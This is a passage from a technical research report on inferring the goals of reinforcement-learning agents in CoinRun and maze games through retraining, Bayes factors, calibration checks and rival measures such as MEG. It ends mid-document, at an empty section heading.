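The observer doesn't know $q$ and has to estimate it from the new agents, but ten runs can easily miss a rare outcome. If $q$ were 0.1, there would be about a 35% chance that none of 10 coin-trained agents would behave like the target. Using the observed rate of zero as the estimate would then make the Bayes factor infinite.

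A more cautious approach is to find the largest $q$ that would still give no such agent in $n$ runs at least 5% of the time. This is the 95% upper bound:

$$(1-q)^n = 0.05, \qquad q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The limit on the Bayes factor is then at least about $n/3$. The table gives more exact values. Its computing times are based on the 30 hours on one V100 graphics processor that Langosco and colleagues report for each training run, assuming the observer trains $n$ agents on each of the two rewards.

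| Coin-trained runs, none like the target | Upper bound on $q$ | Limit on the Bayes factor | Processor hours for both rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.26 | at least 3.9 | 600 |
| 30 | 0.095 | at least 10.5 | 1,800 |
| 100 | 0.030 | at least 34 | 6,000 |
| 300 | 0.0099 | at least 100 | 18,000 |

With even prior odds, a factor of 3.9 gives a posterior of 0.79 for the end reward, and a factor of 10.5 gives 0.91. If even one of 30 coin-trained agents behaves like the target, the upper bound on $q$ rises to about 0.15 and the limit falls from 10.5 to 6.7.

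These limits assume that all end-trained agents match the target, but the observer also has to estimate how many do. If all 30 match, the 95% lower bound on $r$ is 0.905, and the cautious factor falls from 10.5 to 9.5.

A Bayesian observer could average over the possible values of $q$ and $r$ instead of taking the worst plausible ones. If every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely beforehand and the runs separate perfectly, the factor is $n+1$, so 30 runs on each reward give a factor of 31. Either this average or the cautious bound of 10.5 is legitimate if the observer chooses which to use before seeing the results. The average depends on the prior for $q$, which matters most when there are few runs.

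The observer can get more from the same number of runs by dividing them unequally, because the limit is much more sensitive to $q$ than to $r$. With 50 coin-trained and 10 end-trained agents, all behaving as expected, the bounds are 0.058 for $q$ and 0.74 for $r$. Their ratio is about 12.7, compared with 9.5 for 30 of each. Both splits take 1,800 hours.

### How much agents vary between seeds

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of $q$ for CoinRun agents trained on randomised levels. Langosco and colleagues report consistent results across seeds, but for agents trained with the coin at the end of the level. Shah and colleagues published only averages over their 10 seeds.

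Research on agent performance gives reason to expect considerable variation between training runs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) describes 10 runs that differed only in their seeds. Each used TRPO, a predecessor of PPO, to train a simulated body to run. When the researchers split the runs into two groups of five, the averages differed so much that a standard test gave a p-value of 0.0016, which would normally suggest that the groups had used different methods. This is only one split on one task, and it concerns performance, which can differ between agents with the same goal and be the same for agents with different goals.

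The same paper criticises reporting only the best few of many runs. In a retraining test, such selection could decide the verdict. If the observer treats every coin-trained agent that runs past coins as a failed run and replaces it, the estimate of $q$ will be zero however common such agents are. The observer can drop runs that never learn to play, but only under a rule fixed in advance that doesn't depend on what the agents do about coins.

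*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends running a pilot of about 10 seeds to measure how much the results vary, then choosing the smallest difference worth detecting and calculating how many seeds that requires. This method suits an average, such as the difference in coin capture between two groups of agents, but it needs adapting for $q$ because it could mislead an observer about how many runs are enough. Ten coin-seekers in a row would show no variation in goal and suggest that no more runs are needed, even though $q$ could still be as high as 0.26.

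*How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) explains how the number of seeds affects the error rates of the t-test and the bootstrap, and warns that these rates can be wrong when the data don't meet a test's assumptions. For example, the bootstrap can fail when exceptions are rare. It estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the observed runs, so if none of those runs is an exception, none of the new samples will contain one, and the uncertainty about $q$ will appear to be zero. The upper bound in the table avoids this problem.

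Current research on agents' goals still often uses many episodes and few seeds. Brown and Young tested each of their maze agents for 27,600 episodes, 100 in each of 276 environments, but trained only one agent per training pipeline. They list the single seed as a limitation and argue that having many similar pipelines partly makes up for it. Their argument is reasonable for finding general patterns, such as whether shape matters more than colour, but one agent per pipeline can't show how often the same pipeline would produce an agent with a different preference.

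### Cutting the cost

Thirty runs on each reward would occupy one V100 for 75 days, or eight for just over nine days. This is feasible for a research group, but repeating it for every share of randomised levels or every additional candidate reward would take a lot of computing time. Newer processors would shorten the runs, while the other ways to save time change the agents or the estimate.

Using a smaller environment would save the most time. Brown and Young trained for 3 million steps in each stage, which is 1.5% of the CoinRun total. If each step took as long as in CoinRun, 60 such runs would take 27 hours instead of 1,800. But the target agent would also have to come from the smaller environment, and the verdict would apply only to that agent.

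The result might not carry over to CoinRun, because the same share of randomised levels can have different effects in different games. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* used small grid worlds and varied the share of levels that distinguished the intended goal from the proxy. With ordinary random sampling of levels, agents needed a share of about 10% to avoid misgeneralisation when the cheese was usually in a corner, but only about 1% when it was usually on a dish. In CoinRun, 2% was enough for a large improvement. Using a share chosen in one game for another could therefore give a very different $q$.

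Small environments can also remove part of the problem. The agents in those grid worlds see the whole maze at once, but a CoinRun agent sees only part of its level. If a CoinRun agent fails to turn back, it may have lost sight of the coin, which can't explain the same failure in the grid worlds.

Another risk of keeping CoinRun and training for less time is that more coin-trained agents might ignore coins, since much longer training made agents slightly more likely to learn the intended goal in the task with the dish. More agents might also play badly.

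Another way to save time is to train one agent for the first half of the 200 million steps, then copy it and finish training each copy separately. Sixty copies would take 915 hours, with 15 for the shared half and 900 for the rest. But the copies would no longer be independent. If the shared half determines whether an agent seeks coins, they amount to one training run. Five shared beginnings with six coin-trained copies each would produce 30 agents, but possibly only five independent results. If there were no exceptions among those five, the upper bound on $q$ would be 0.45 and the limit would be 2.2, far below the 10.5 that 30 separate runs would support.

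A safer version starts from 30 different seeds and makes two copies of each half-trained agent, one for each reward. If the first half uses the original levels, where the two rewards tie, sharing it introduces no difference between the two groups. This takes 1,350 hours and keeps the 30 pairs independent, but the copies still inherit the habit of running right. Brown and Young found that values from early training can inhibit the formation of new ones, and that reversing the order of two stages can significantly change an agent's final preferences. Coin-trained copies might therefore keep ignoring coins more often than agents trained on randomised levels from the start, which would raise $q$ and weaken the verdict.

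A surrogate model, such as the smooth surface that Kangasrääsiö and Kaski fitted to their simulations, replaces some training runs with predictions. It can't interpolate between the two candidate rewards, but it can between shares of randomised levels, because the share varies continuously. An observer could train a few coin-rewarded agents at each of several shares and fit a smooth curve for $q$. This would work well if $q$ fell gradually. If $q$ fell suddenly between shares of 0% and 2%, the curve could spread the drop over a wider range and give the wrong value where the observer most needed it.

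Latent policy gradients, Brown and Young's method for predicting preferences from a description of the training, would need no new runs once fitted. But the method gives one prediction for each pipeline and doesn't model the effect of the seed, so $q$ would still have to be estimated from agents trained with different seeds. The method could help an observer choose which levels and rewards to test with full training runs.

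## Controls and the standard for a pass

An observer who retrains agents on two candidate rewards can nearly always compute a posterior for the target agent, even if the method doesn't work. To test the method, an experimenter has to apply it to several agents for which the correct answer differs, and decide beforehand what counts as success. The closest published check is the small gridworld calculation that Langosco and colleagues used to try out their definition of goal misgeneralisation.

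### The gridworld calculation

The definition's comparison between an agent and a goalless "device" comes from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018). To test it, Langosco and colleagues fixed a start square and a goal square on a 20-by-20 grid and scripted four types of path, each beginning at a random square.

| Type of path | What the script does | Agent score | Device score | Probability of an agent |
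|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Takes the shortest path to the goal, which is in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Misgeneralising | Takes the shortest path to the usual place, though the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Incompetent | Moves at random for 50 steps, but follows the memorised route if it crosses it | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust | Takes the shortest path to the goal, wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

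The scores are negative logarithms of probabilities, so a lower score means a better explanation. The agent score comes from the noisy planner described earlier, averaged over every possible goal square and every rate of error. Orseau and colleagues give the average over error rates in closed form. With four possible moves and a single best move in each square, a path of $T$ steps, of which $T^{+}$ are best steps, has probability

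$$p(\tau \mid R) = \frac{1}{(T+1)\binom{T}{T^{+}}}\left(\frac{1}{3}\right)^{T-T^{+}}$$

A perfect 20-step path has probability 1/21, which gives a score of about 3. One wrong step raises the score to about 7, and guessing every move at random would score 27.7. The agent explanation also receives a further penalty for not specifying the goal square in advance.

A device in this calculation picks its move from two facts only: its last move and the kind of cell it is facing. Both explanations start with a probability of 0.5, so

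$$P(\text{agent} \mid \tau) = \frac{p_{\rm agt}(\tau)}{p_{\rm agt}(\tau) + p_{\rm dev}(\tau)}$$

The misgeneralising path favours the agent explanation over the device explanation by 15.9 nats, or odds of several million to one. The result for the incompetent path is less clear. Fifty random choices among four moves score $50 \ln 4 \approx 69.3$ under pure guessing, and the device explanation scores 69, so it did no better than guessing. The figure of 0.0674 therefore means only that the agent explanation did slightly worse. Orseau and colleagues got a similar result for 100 random steps, with a probability of 0.08 that the steps came from an agent.

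### Having a goal and having this goal

The calculation shows that the formula can distinguish purposeful movement from aimless movement, but not that it finds the right goal, because the agent score sums the contributions of all the squares. The same numbers would give a posterior for each square, but Langosco and colleagues report only the probability of an agent. The posterior from a single path might have given several squares similar probabilities, since a shortest path to one square is often the start of a shortest path to squares beyond it.

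Orseau and colleagues tracked the posterior over individual goals in a gridworld with four coloured balloons. In one path, the system headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. Several balloons remained plausible for long stretches, and the posterior settled on the last one only after the system had passed the entrance to a corridor. Whether the system counted as an agent or a device also depended on whether the agent model allowed its goal to change. The device explanation scored 64.5, where lower is better. An agent with one fixed goal scored 92.1, so under that model the system would have counted as a device. An agent that could change its goal scored 30.3, which made agent the better explanation.

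The scripts also limit the result because a scripted path to the goal's old position contains exactly the behaviour that the agent model predicts, whereas a trained network might hesitate at corners, get stuck or be drawn slightly towards the moved goal. Some competent behaviour may not look like an agent's. Orseau and colleagues had one system follow the walls, and an onlooker might say that it wanted to avoid them. The device explanation fitted much better, scoring 20.1 against 45.6 for the agent explanation, where lower is better. "Keep moving right and jump when something is in the way" is a similar rule, so the CoinRun agent might also count as a device if the family of devices were rich enough. Langosco and colleagues did not make the calculation for CoinRun, and they say that it quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

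### Agents with known answers

A test of retraining on CoinRun needs trained networks instead of scripts, and should include some for which "the end of the level" is the wrong answer. No experiment has used the set proposed below.

| Agent | Correct answer about its goal | Mistake it would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Coin reward, original levels | The end of the level | Naming the coin because training rewarded it |
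| Coin reward, randomised levels | The coin | Naming the end for every agent that runs right |
| Coin reward, a small share of randomised levels | Differs from agent to agent | Judging by the training recipe and not by the agent |
| Barely trained | Neither | Finding a goal in clumsiness |
| A pair with the coin and end rewards, original levels | The end of the level for both, with no answer about which reward trained which | Information leaking into the inference |

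The correct answer is hardest to establish for agents trained on levels with a few random coins. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* proves that when the levels that distinguish two goals are rare enough, a policy that pursues the proxy still earns a near-optimal average return. Training can then produce either goal, so the experimenter has to test each agent to find out which one it learned. These tests must use different levels from the ones the observer sees, because otherwise the "correct" answer and the inference would rest on the same recordings. Some agents will probably be mixed, going for coins on the ground but not those on ledges, and for them a posterior that gives the two goals similar probabilities would be reasonable.

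An experimenter can easily make barely trained agents by saving a copy of a network early in its training. A badly chosen summary of their behavior can misclassify them. Suppose such an agent dies early in most levels and takes the coin in 10% of them, while coin-seekers take it in 95% and end-seekers in 55.5%, as in the earlier illustration. An observer who compares only these rates would classify the agent as an end-seeker, because 10% is closer to 55.5% than to 95%. The observer therefore needs a third possible answer, "matches neither", which has the same role as the device in the gridworld calculation.

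The experimenter also needs a rule for which agents count as incompetent. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) point out in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that Langosco and colleagues define goal-directedness formally but never define low reward. A common convention scores random play as 0 and human play as 1. For CoinRun, the upper mark could instead be the average score of fully trained agents on the original levels, where getting the coin and reaching the end take the same skills. An agent near 0 on that scale is incompetent, while the misgeneralised agent should be near 1.

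No valid method can determine which member of the pair had which reward, because the two rewards are equal on the original levels, where the agents are trained. The pair therefore serves as a check on the experiment. If the experimenter assigns the rewards to 20 such agents by tossing a coin, an observer who guesses will identify 15 or more correctly only about 2% of the time. Such a result would be a reason to look for a leak, such as a file name or a version of the network that somebody chose by its score on randomised levels.

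The controls need less extra training than they appear to, because the misgeneralised agents also serve as the coin-rewarded half of the pair and the barely trained agents can be taken from runs already under way. Ten agents of each remaining kind take 40 full runs, or 1,200 processor hours at 30 hours each, in addition to the 1,800 hours for 30 reference agents on each reward. Whoever trains the agents should pass them to the observer without labels, and the observer should fix the test levels, the summary statistics and the tolerance before receiving them.

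### Three standards of success

To pass, the test must first give the proxy goal a posterior of at least 0.9 when the target is a misgeneralised agent. With 30 reference agents on each reward, all behaving as expected, the cautious Bayes factor worked out earlier is 9.5, which gives a posterior of 0.905. A threshold of 0.95 would fail even a perfect result, so 0.9 is about as strict as 30 agents per reward allow. The test must also give the coin a posterior of at least 0.9 when the target is a coin-seeker. Without this control, an observer who answered "the end" for every agent would pass.

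A goal should also predict what the agent does somewhere new. Brown and Young's two-object mazes are a good model for this part of the test. Some of the objects had a colour or shape that no agent had met in training, and an agent could reach either object or neither, so each maze had three possible outcomes. Brown and Young measured the error of their training-based predictions by the KL divergence, which penalises misplaced probability even when a prediction correctly identifies the most likely outcome.

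In CoinRun, the new environment could be a level that forks, with one branch leading to the coin in a dead end and the other to the end of the level. Suppose, again with invented figures, that end-trained agents take the branch to the end 90% of the time and coin-trained agents 15%. An observer with a posterior of 0.95 for the end predicts that the target will take that branch in $0.95 \times 0.9 + 0.05 \times 0.15$, or about 86%, of levels. If the target does so in 88%, the KL divergence is about 0.001 nats. Predicting 50% would have given a divergence of 0.33 nats, and a posterior of 0.95 for the coin would have given 1.13.

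That success would still be unimpressive if a simpler forecast did as well. The forecast "It will go on ignoring coins, as it did in the randomised levels" requires no new agents and gives nearly the same prediction at the fork. The useful forks are those where habit and goal lead to different moves, such as when the way to the end doubles back to the left. The permeable-wall results suggest that the standard agent would keep moving right and fail there, in which case "the end of the level" would overstate what it had learned to pursue.

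The remaining standard is that stated probabilities match success rates. If the observer gives a probability of 0.9 to each of 100 verdicts, about 90 should be correct. *How accurate are Bayes factor-based null hypothesis tests?* (2024) describes this property, calibration, for choices between statistical models: a model with posterior probability $q$ should be the true one in a proportion $q$ of such cases. Calibration matters because a user should be able to judge from the posterior how far to trust the verdict. Testing it requires more than a single CoinRun agent.

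### Testing the method on its own simulations

Statisticians have a standard way to check calibration with simulated data. In *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018) recommend repeatedly drawing a true answer from the prior, simulating data from it, running the inference and comparing the result with the truth. For retraining, the experimenter would choose a reward by coin toss, train an agent on it, and have the observer, who isn't told the reward, infer it from the agent's behaviour.

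The test must be repeated because, as Talts and colleagues explain, a test with one known truth can mislead in both directions. A correct program may miss the truth because the data happened to be unusual, while a faulty program that makes every posterior too wide may appear to have found it. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) adds that Bayesian inference is in general calibrated only on average over the prior, not for any one true value. A method could therefore be perfectly calibrated over both rewards together but do badly whenever the reward is for the coin.

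When the unknown is a number, Talts and colleagues look at where the true value ranks among draws from the posterior. If the inference is correct, every rank is equally likely. With only two candidates there is little to rank, and a simpler check is whether the average posterior equals the prior, as it must if the inference is correct. *Workflow Techniques for the Robust Use of Bayes Factors* (2021) applied this check to two hypotheses, each with a prior of 50%, and found an average posterior of roughly 50%.

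That check is too weak for CoinRun. An observer could put 0.99 on whichever reward looks more likely and be right 90% of the time for each reward. The errors on the two sides would cancel, so the average posterior for the end reward would be exactly 0.5, and the observer would pass despite being badly overconfident. Multiplying evidence from episodes as if each came from a different agent would produce this kind of overconfidence. To catch it, the experimenter has to count how many of the verdicts stated at 0.99 were correct.

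An observer who always answers 0.5 passes even the stricter check, since half of those answers are right. Retraining on the original levels always gives 0.5. A pass must therefore require confident verdicts as well as calibration.

The experimenter can reuse the reference agents for much of this work. Each of the 60 agents takes a turn as the target, and the observer infers its reward from the other 59. Suppose that 27 of the 30 end-trained agents and 3 of the 30 coin-trained agents run past coins. The observer will put about 0.9 on the end reward for each of these 30 agents, and will be correct for 27 of them. Thirty verdicts give only a rough estimate of the long-run success rate. If that rate were only 80%, the observer would still get 27 or more right about 12% of the time. The 60 turns also share most of their reference agents, so they aren't 60 independent tests.

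### Why a pass on simulated agents may not carry over

Simulation-based calibration only tests whether the observer draws the right conclusions from the assumed process. Talts and colleagues say that it checks the computation but does not guarantee that the model is rich enough to capture the truth. *Bayes factors and posterior estimation* (2022) notes that this kind of calibration arises only when the prior corresponds to the process that generated the data. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski recovered the penalties they had set in their own gridworld, but their simulator was also the source of the data, so their success has the same limit.

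The observer passed the calibration check on simulated agents, but the CoinRun agent did not come from its simulator. The reference agents trained on randomised levels, and the target trained on original ones. Suppose ten targets like it, each trained on the coin reward from a different seed, all run past coins. An observer with the 60 reference agents above will assign a probability of 0.9 to the end of the level being the goal each time. It will be right about where all ten targets go but wrong about which reward trained them. Its success rate is therefore 100% on the first question and 0% on the second, whereas a calibrated observer would be right about 90% of the time.

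One problem is that simulation-based calibration scores answers against the reward the experimenter drew. It counted the observer's answer of "the end" as wrong for the 3 coin-trained agents that ran past coins, even though the end is where they go. An experimenter who cares about the agent's goal should also score the same answers against each agent's behaviour in the forked levels.

The best available remedy is to measure calibration on the control agents too, because some of them were trained in ways the reference set doesn't cover. Even then, the success rate applies only to that mix of agents. It would differ if ten misgeneralised agents were among 400 rather than 40, and nobody knows how common misgeneralised agents are among the systems an observer would want to examine.

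### A cheaper rival

Retraining costs thousands of processor hours, so it ought to outperform something that costs much less. A good opponent is maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, which MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, define as a measure of how well a given goal predicts an agent's behaviour. It asks how much better one can predict the agent's actions by assuming that it pursues a reward $U$ than by guessing at random:

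$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t \left(\log \pi_{\beta}(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \frac{1}{|A|}\right)\right]$$

Here $\pi_\beta$ is a policy that pursues $U$ with reliability $\beta$, as in Boltzmann rationality, and $|A|$ is the number of available actions. The measure uses whichever $\beta$ predicts best, so an agent that pursues $U$ unreliably can still score above zero. In one example, a mouse can go left or right and moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction has an average log-probability of -0.50, against -0.69 for a uniform random guess, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always moved towards the cheese would score 0.69.

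An observer could use the target's behaviour on randomised levels to calculate one score for the coin and one for the end of the level, then name the goal with the higher score. This requires no reference agents, but it does require the policy $\pi_\beta$, which MacDermott and colleagues computed on a laptop for a grid of 4 by 10 squares. They warn that larger problems may be intractable, so for CoinRun the observer would probably work from a simplified map of each level.

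MEG scores an agent that reliably avoids something as high as one that reliably seeks it. At a fork where one branch leads to the coin and the other to the end, an agent that takes the branch to the end 98% of the time scores about 0.6 towards both. MacDermott and colleagues suggest making the score negative if the agent does worse than random play. This works on a single fork but may not over whole levels, because a skilled agent that ignores coins probably still collects more of them by accident than random play does. Both scores would then be positive, and the observer would have to rely on their sizes.

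The kind of mistakes an agent makes can distort those sizes. In the grid experiments, wind sometimes blew the agent towards a cliff. The optimal policy for the usual reward scored 37.8 towards that reward. A policy that pursued the same reward but departed from the optimal policy with a probability of 10% at each step scored only 2.4. When MacDermott and colleagues used a small neural network to search for the reward that best predicted this second policy, the score rose to 26.1. A likely reason is that $\pi_\beta$ makes harmful mistakes less often than harmless ones, while the second policy slips at random, as often beside a cliff as anywhere else. An observer who picked the highest score would have chosen another reward over the true one.

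Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, propose another measure that takes little computation. They generated 10,000 small decision problems, solved half for a random reward, gave the other half random policies, and trained a classifier to tell the two kinds of policy apart. The most useful clue was whether a policy stayed where it was, which policies from the solved problems did less often. Such a classifier could help screen out incompetent agents, but it estimates how goal-directed a policy is without identifying the goal.

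On the standard CoinRun agent, MEG and retraining would probably both pick the end of the level as the goal, so that agent can't show whether retraining is worth the extra work. A better test would use a coin-seeker like the one imagined earlier, which never learned to turn back because it never had to in training. If an experimenter starts it in the middle of levels with the coin behind it, it runs to the end, and MEG favours the end as its goal. New agents trained with the same restriction would run to the end too, whichever reward they had, so retraining would correctly find those levels uninformative, and the result would depend on levels with the coin ahead. If retraining did no better than MEG even on such an agent, there would be little reason to use it.

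## Other agents with known wrong goals

In CoinRun, both candidate rewards are simple to write down, and the original reward function still applies in the test levels, so running past the coin is clearly a mistake. Researchers have trained other agents and then identified their goals by moving or swapping objects. Some of these agents would allow tests of retraining that CoinRun can't.

### The maze agent that goes to the corner

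Langosco and colleagues modified Maze, another Procgen game, in which the agent is a mouse rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese. The cheese normally lies in a random place, but the researchers always put it in the upper right corner during training. When they then moved it to random places, the agent ignored it and went to the upper right corner.

Reaching the corner of a maze is better evidence of a goal than running right is in CoinRun, because the walls are different in every maze and a mouse that simply moved up and right would get stuck in dead ends. An observer who used this agent could therefore worry less that its apparent goal of reaching the corner is only a habit.

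When the cheese is always in the corner during training, a reward for reaching the cheese and a reward for reaching the corner are equal, as the coin and end rewards are. Langosco and colleagues also let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner, and varied the region's size from 1 to 16. The agents got better at finding cheese elsewhere as the region grew, but they still relied on location until it was quite large.

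Widening the region separates the two rewards during training, but it may not correct the agent's goal. Suppose the region has ten open squares and the cheese is equally likely to be in each. The cheese and corner rewards then agree in only a tenth of the training mazes, so they produce different agents. Agents trained on the cheese reward should learn to enter the region and look for the cheese, while those trained on the corner reward should go straight to the corner. The target agent was trained on the cheese reward, so it should behave like the first group.

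An observer who retrains on the target's own mazes would therefore conclude with confidence that its goal is the cheese. But if the cheese is in the lower left, the target may still go to the upper right. Faithful retraining could therefore lead the observer to the wrong goal here, whereas in CoinRun it leaves them undecided. This is a prediction, not a reported result. Checking it would take little work, since the same mazes can be used for every region size.

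The agent's goal is also harder to describe. "The cheese" is wrong when the cheese is far away, and "the corner" is wrong when the cheese is nearby. "Go to the upper right region, and take the cheese if it is there" covers both cases, but an observer limited to the first two descriptions could not express it.

### Yellow gem or red line

In another maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a randomly placed yellow diagonal line. They tested it in mazes with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, so that it had to choose between the colour and the shape it had trained on. It occasionally got stuck in a corner, but it went for the gem 89% of the time (n = 102), leaving out cases where it had to pass through the red line to get there. Given sampling error alone, the true rate could be anywhere from about 82% to 94%.

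It's not clear that the maze agent was wrong to choose the gem over the red line. In CoinRun, a coin in the middle of a level is still worth 10, so an agent that ignores it loses reward. But if we read the maze reward literally, the gem and the red line are both worth nothing, because neither is a yellow diagonal line. Langosco and colleagues call the choice goal misgeneralisation only if the agent was meant to collect lines and not gems. That depends on what the designer wanted, which the training reward doesn't record.

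This makes the agent a useful control for a different kind of error. An observer could train new agents on two candidate rewards, one for anything yellow and one for any diagonal line, in mazes that contain both test objects. The target should resemble the agents trained on yellow. The observer can then report a preference for colour, but it would be a mistake to present this as a fault the method has discovered.

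The target chose the gem 89% of the time, but new agents trained on the yellow reward might choose it nearly every time and so match the target imperfectly. A reward that gives 10 for yellow and something less for a diagonal line might fit better, though the observer would have to decide how much less. A similar compromise is possible in principle in CoinRun, but coins affect the standard agent's behavior so little that it would hardly matter.

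### The key collector

The third agent that Langosco and colleagues trained in a maze had to collect keys and use them to open chests. Opening a chest used up a key and was the only way to earn a reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful, but the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests.

The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it left a chest unopened and spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the keys already in its inventory, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen. Langosco and colleagues describe its goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests.

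"Sometimes visiting chests" is difficult to turn into a reward. An agent trained on a candidate reward of 1 for each key and nothing for chests has no reason to seek out chests, but the target does seek them out. If the reward is only for chests, a well-trained agent has no reason to collect spare keys. Rewarding both might produce something like the target, but the observer has to choose the ratio. The rule for ending an episode also matters, because if opening the last chest ends it, an agent that gets any reward for keys has a reason to collect the remaining keys first.

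The key and chest rewards don't tie in the original mazes, because an agent receives the key reward when it picks up a key and the chest reward only later. New agents trained on one reward would therefore get different training data from those trained on the other, starting with the first key. Agents trained for keys might rarely open a chest, so the target would probably match the chest-trained agents even in the original mazes. As with the widened cheese region, faithful retraining would then recover the training reward without revealing that the agent overvalues keys.

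A noisily optimal model could also have trouble with this agent. With the discount factor of 0.999 that Langosco and colleagues used, a detour of 50 steps lowers the value of a later chest by only about 5%. The model assumes that agents often make mistakes that lose little reward, so collecting a useless key would be weak evidence against the chest reward. In CoinRun, running past the coin loses the whole reward, so under the same model it is much stronger evidence against the coin reward.

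Retraining has a clear advantage here because a new network that learns from the same images might also chase the pictures in the inventory. A perfect planner with any sensible reward for keys would not chase them, because the pictures can't be collected. If the new network did, the observer would know that the chase comes from how such networks see the screen, and would not need to invent a reward to explain it.

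### Agents between the two goals

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* contains simpler versions of these tasks, on grids of 15 by 15 squares, and defines the proxy goals for cheese precisely. In one task, the intended goal gives a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese, and the proxy gives 1 for reaching the top left corner for the first time, so an agent can't collect the proxy reward repeatedly by stepping in and out of the corner. In another task, the cheese usually lies on a dish, and the proxy gives 1 for reaching the dish. The dish can move around the maze, so neither a fixed place nor a direction of travel can explain the agent's behaviour.

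The experiments vary the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. A distinguishing level is one where an agent can pursue the proxy perfectly and still do badly on the intended goal. Small shares leave the proxy goal in place because ignoring the intended goal barely lowers the average return. If the return on each level lies between 0 and 1, ignoring the intended goal lowers it by at most 1 on a distinguishing level and not at all elsewhere. At a share of 1%, the average return falls by at most 0.01, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible return may not remove the proxy goal.

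Agents trained by random level sampling earned a high proxy return on such levels when these had been rare in training. A test of retraining can use that return as the right answer, since it has the same form as a candidate reward.

The keys-and-chests task in this study has 3 keys and 10 chests in most training levels, and 10 keys and 3 chests in the distinguishing levels. The agent can open at most three chests in either kind, so a lower score in the distinguishing levels can't come from a shortage of rewards. As in the corner task, agents trained by random sampling needed about 10% of their training levels to be distinguishing ones to avoid misgeneralising.

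Some agents end up between the two goals. To map each agent's behaviour, the researchers kept the walls and the mouse's starting square fixed and moved the cheese through 122 positions. Agents trained with more distinguishing levels reached the cheese in more of these positions. The maps come from one seed per setting, so they don't show how much agents vary between seeds. But they suggest that "cheese-seeker" and "corner-seeker" are the ends of a range, and that a single success rate might not show which positions an agent ignores. An experimenter testing retraining could check whether the reference agents ignore the same positions as the target.

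The study also provides agents that differ only in how training selected their levels. One method, ACCEL, stores levels where the agent seems to fall short of the best possible return and makes small edits to them. When ACCEL could calculate that best return exactly, it was effective at preventing misgeneralisation in all three tasks. When it had to estimate the best return from the highest return seen so far, it did worse than random sampling in the keys and chests task. High returns are hard to reach by chance in levels with few chests, so the estimate was too low and ACCEL did not select the levels that would have corrected the agent. Two agents can therefore have different goals despite having the same reward and the same underlying supply of levels, so someone who knew only the reward and the supply could not tell the agents apart in advance.

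### A large collection of maze agents

Brown and Young trained far more agents, 298 in total, to reach a goal object in a maze of 8 by 8 squares. Reaching the object gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, every other step gives −0.1, and the agent has 200 steps. Three colours and four shapes give 12 possible goal objects. Brown and Young trained one agent on each, then trained copies of those agents further on each of the red and black objects, which added 96 agents. They trained the other 190 in one or two stages with distractors, which are second objects that have no effect on the reward.

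The 276 test environments cover every possible pair of 24 objects. For each agent, Brown and Young scored the objects the way the Elo system rates chess players. On held-out pairs, excluding those where the agent had little preference, the scores predicted which object the agent preferred with 89.73% accuracy.

That figure concerns preferences fitted to an agent's own choices, so it shows that the choices are consistent, not that they are wrong. For an agent trained on a single object, only 23 of the 276 environments contain that object, and choosing the other object would clearly go against the reward only in those 23. In the other 253, the reward doesn't favour either object, as with the gem and the red line.

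This collection is more varied than CoinRun because it has hundreds of agents with different right answers. An observer who always gave the same answer, or who guessed the most recent training goal, would do badly on it.

### How latent policy gradients work

Latent policy gradients, Brown and Young's prediction method, replace the trained network, with its 4.8 million parameters, by ten numbers that change during an imaginary training run. An object is described by a list $\phi$ of ten zeros and ones, with a one for its colour and a one for its shape. Its value to the agent is

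$$v(\phi) = \phi \cdot S w$$

where $w$ holds the ten numbers and $S$ is the saliency matrix, which sets how strongly each feature affects learning. $S$ is the same for all agents. In an environment with objects $a$ and $b$, the predicted probability of reaching $a$ first is

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{v(a)}}{1 + e^{v(a)} + e^{v(b)}}$$

The 1 in the denominator stands for reaching neither.

Training on a goal object $g$ raises the probability of reaching it, with a bonus of size $\tau$ for staying unpredictable. The two effects balance when the goal's value is $1/\tau$. If training starts from $w_0$ and continues until that point, the result is

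$$w = w_0 + \frac{1/\tau - \phi_g \cdot S w_0}{\lVert S^{\top}\phi_g \rVert^2}\; S^{\top}\phi_g$$

The numerator is how far the goal's current value falls short of $1/\tau$. The rest of the formula divides that shortfall among the features, giving more to the salient ones. For a second stage, the final $w$ of the first stage becomes the new $w_0$. The formula is exact only without a distractor, and the fitted model takes 100 small steps per stage instead of computing the final $w$ directly. The fitted $\tau$ was 0.698, so a fully trained goal has a value of about 1.43. The model predicts that an agent will reach such a goal about 81% of the time when the goal is the only object.

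The formula explains why goals from early training persist. Suppose all features are equally salient, don't affect one another and start at zero. Training on a blue diamond gives blue and diamond half of $1/\tau$ each. Training next on a red cross changes only red and cross, so the agent stays attracted to blue things and diamonds. Brown and Young saw this in an agent trained on that sequence.

If the first goal is a red diamond instead, red already has half of $1/\tau$ when training on the red cross begins. This training adds the other half, split equally between red and cross, so red ends with three quarters and cross with one quarter. Training on the red cross alone would give half to each. The real agent with this history also valued red more, and cross much less, than it would have without the first stage.

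### When shape counts for more than colour

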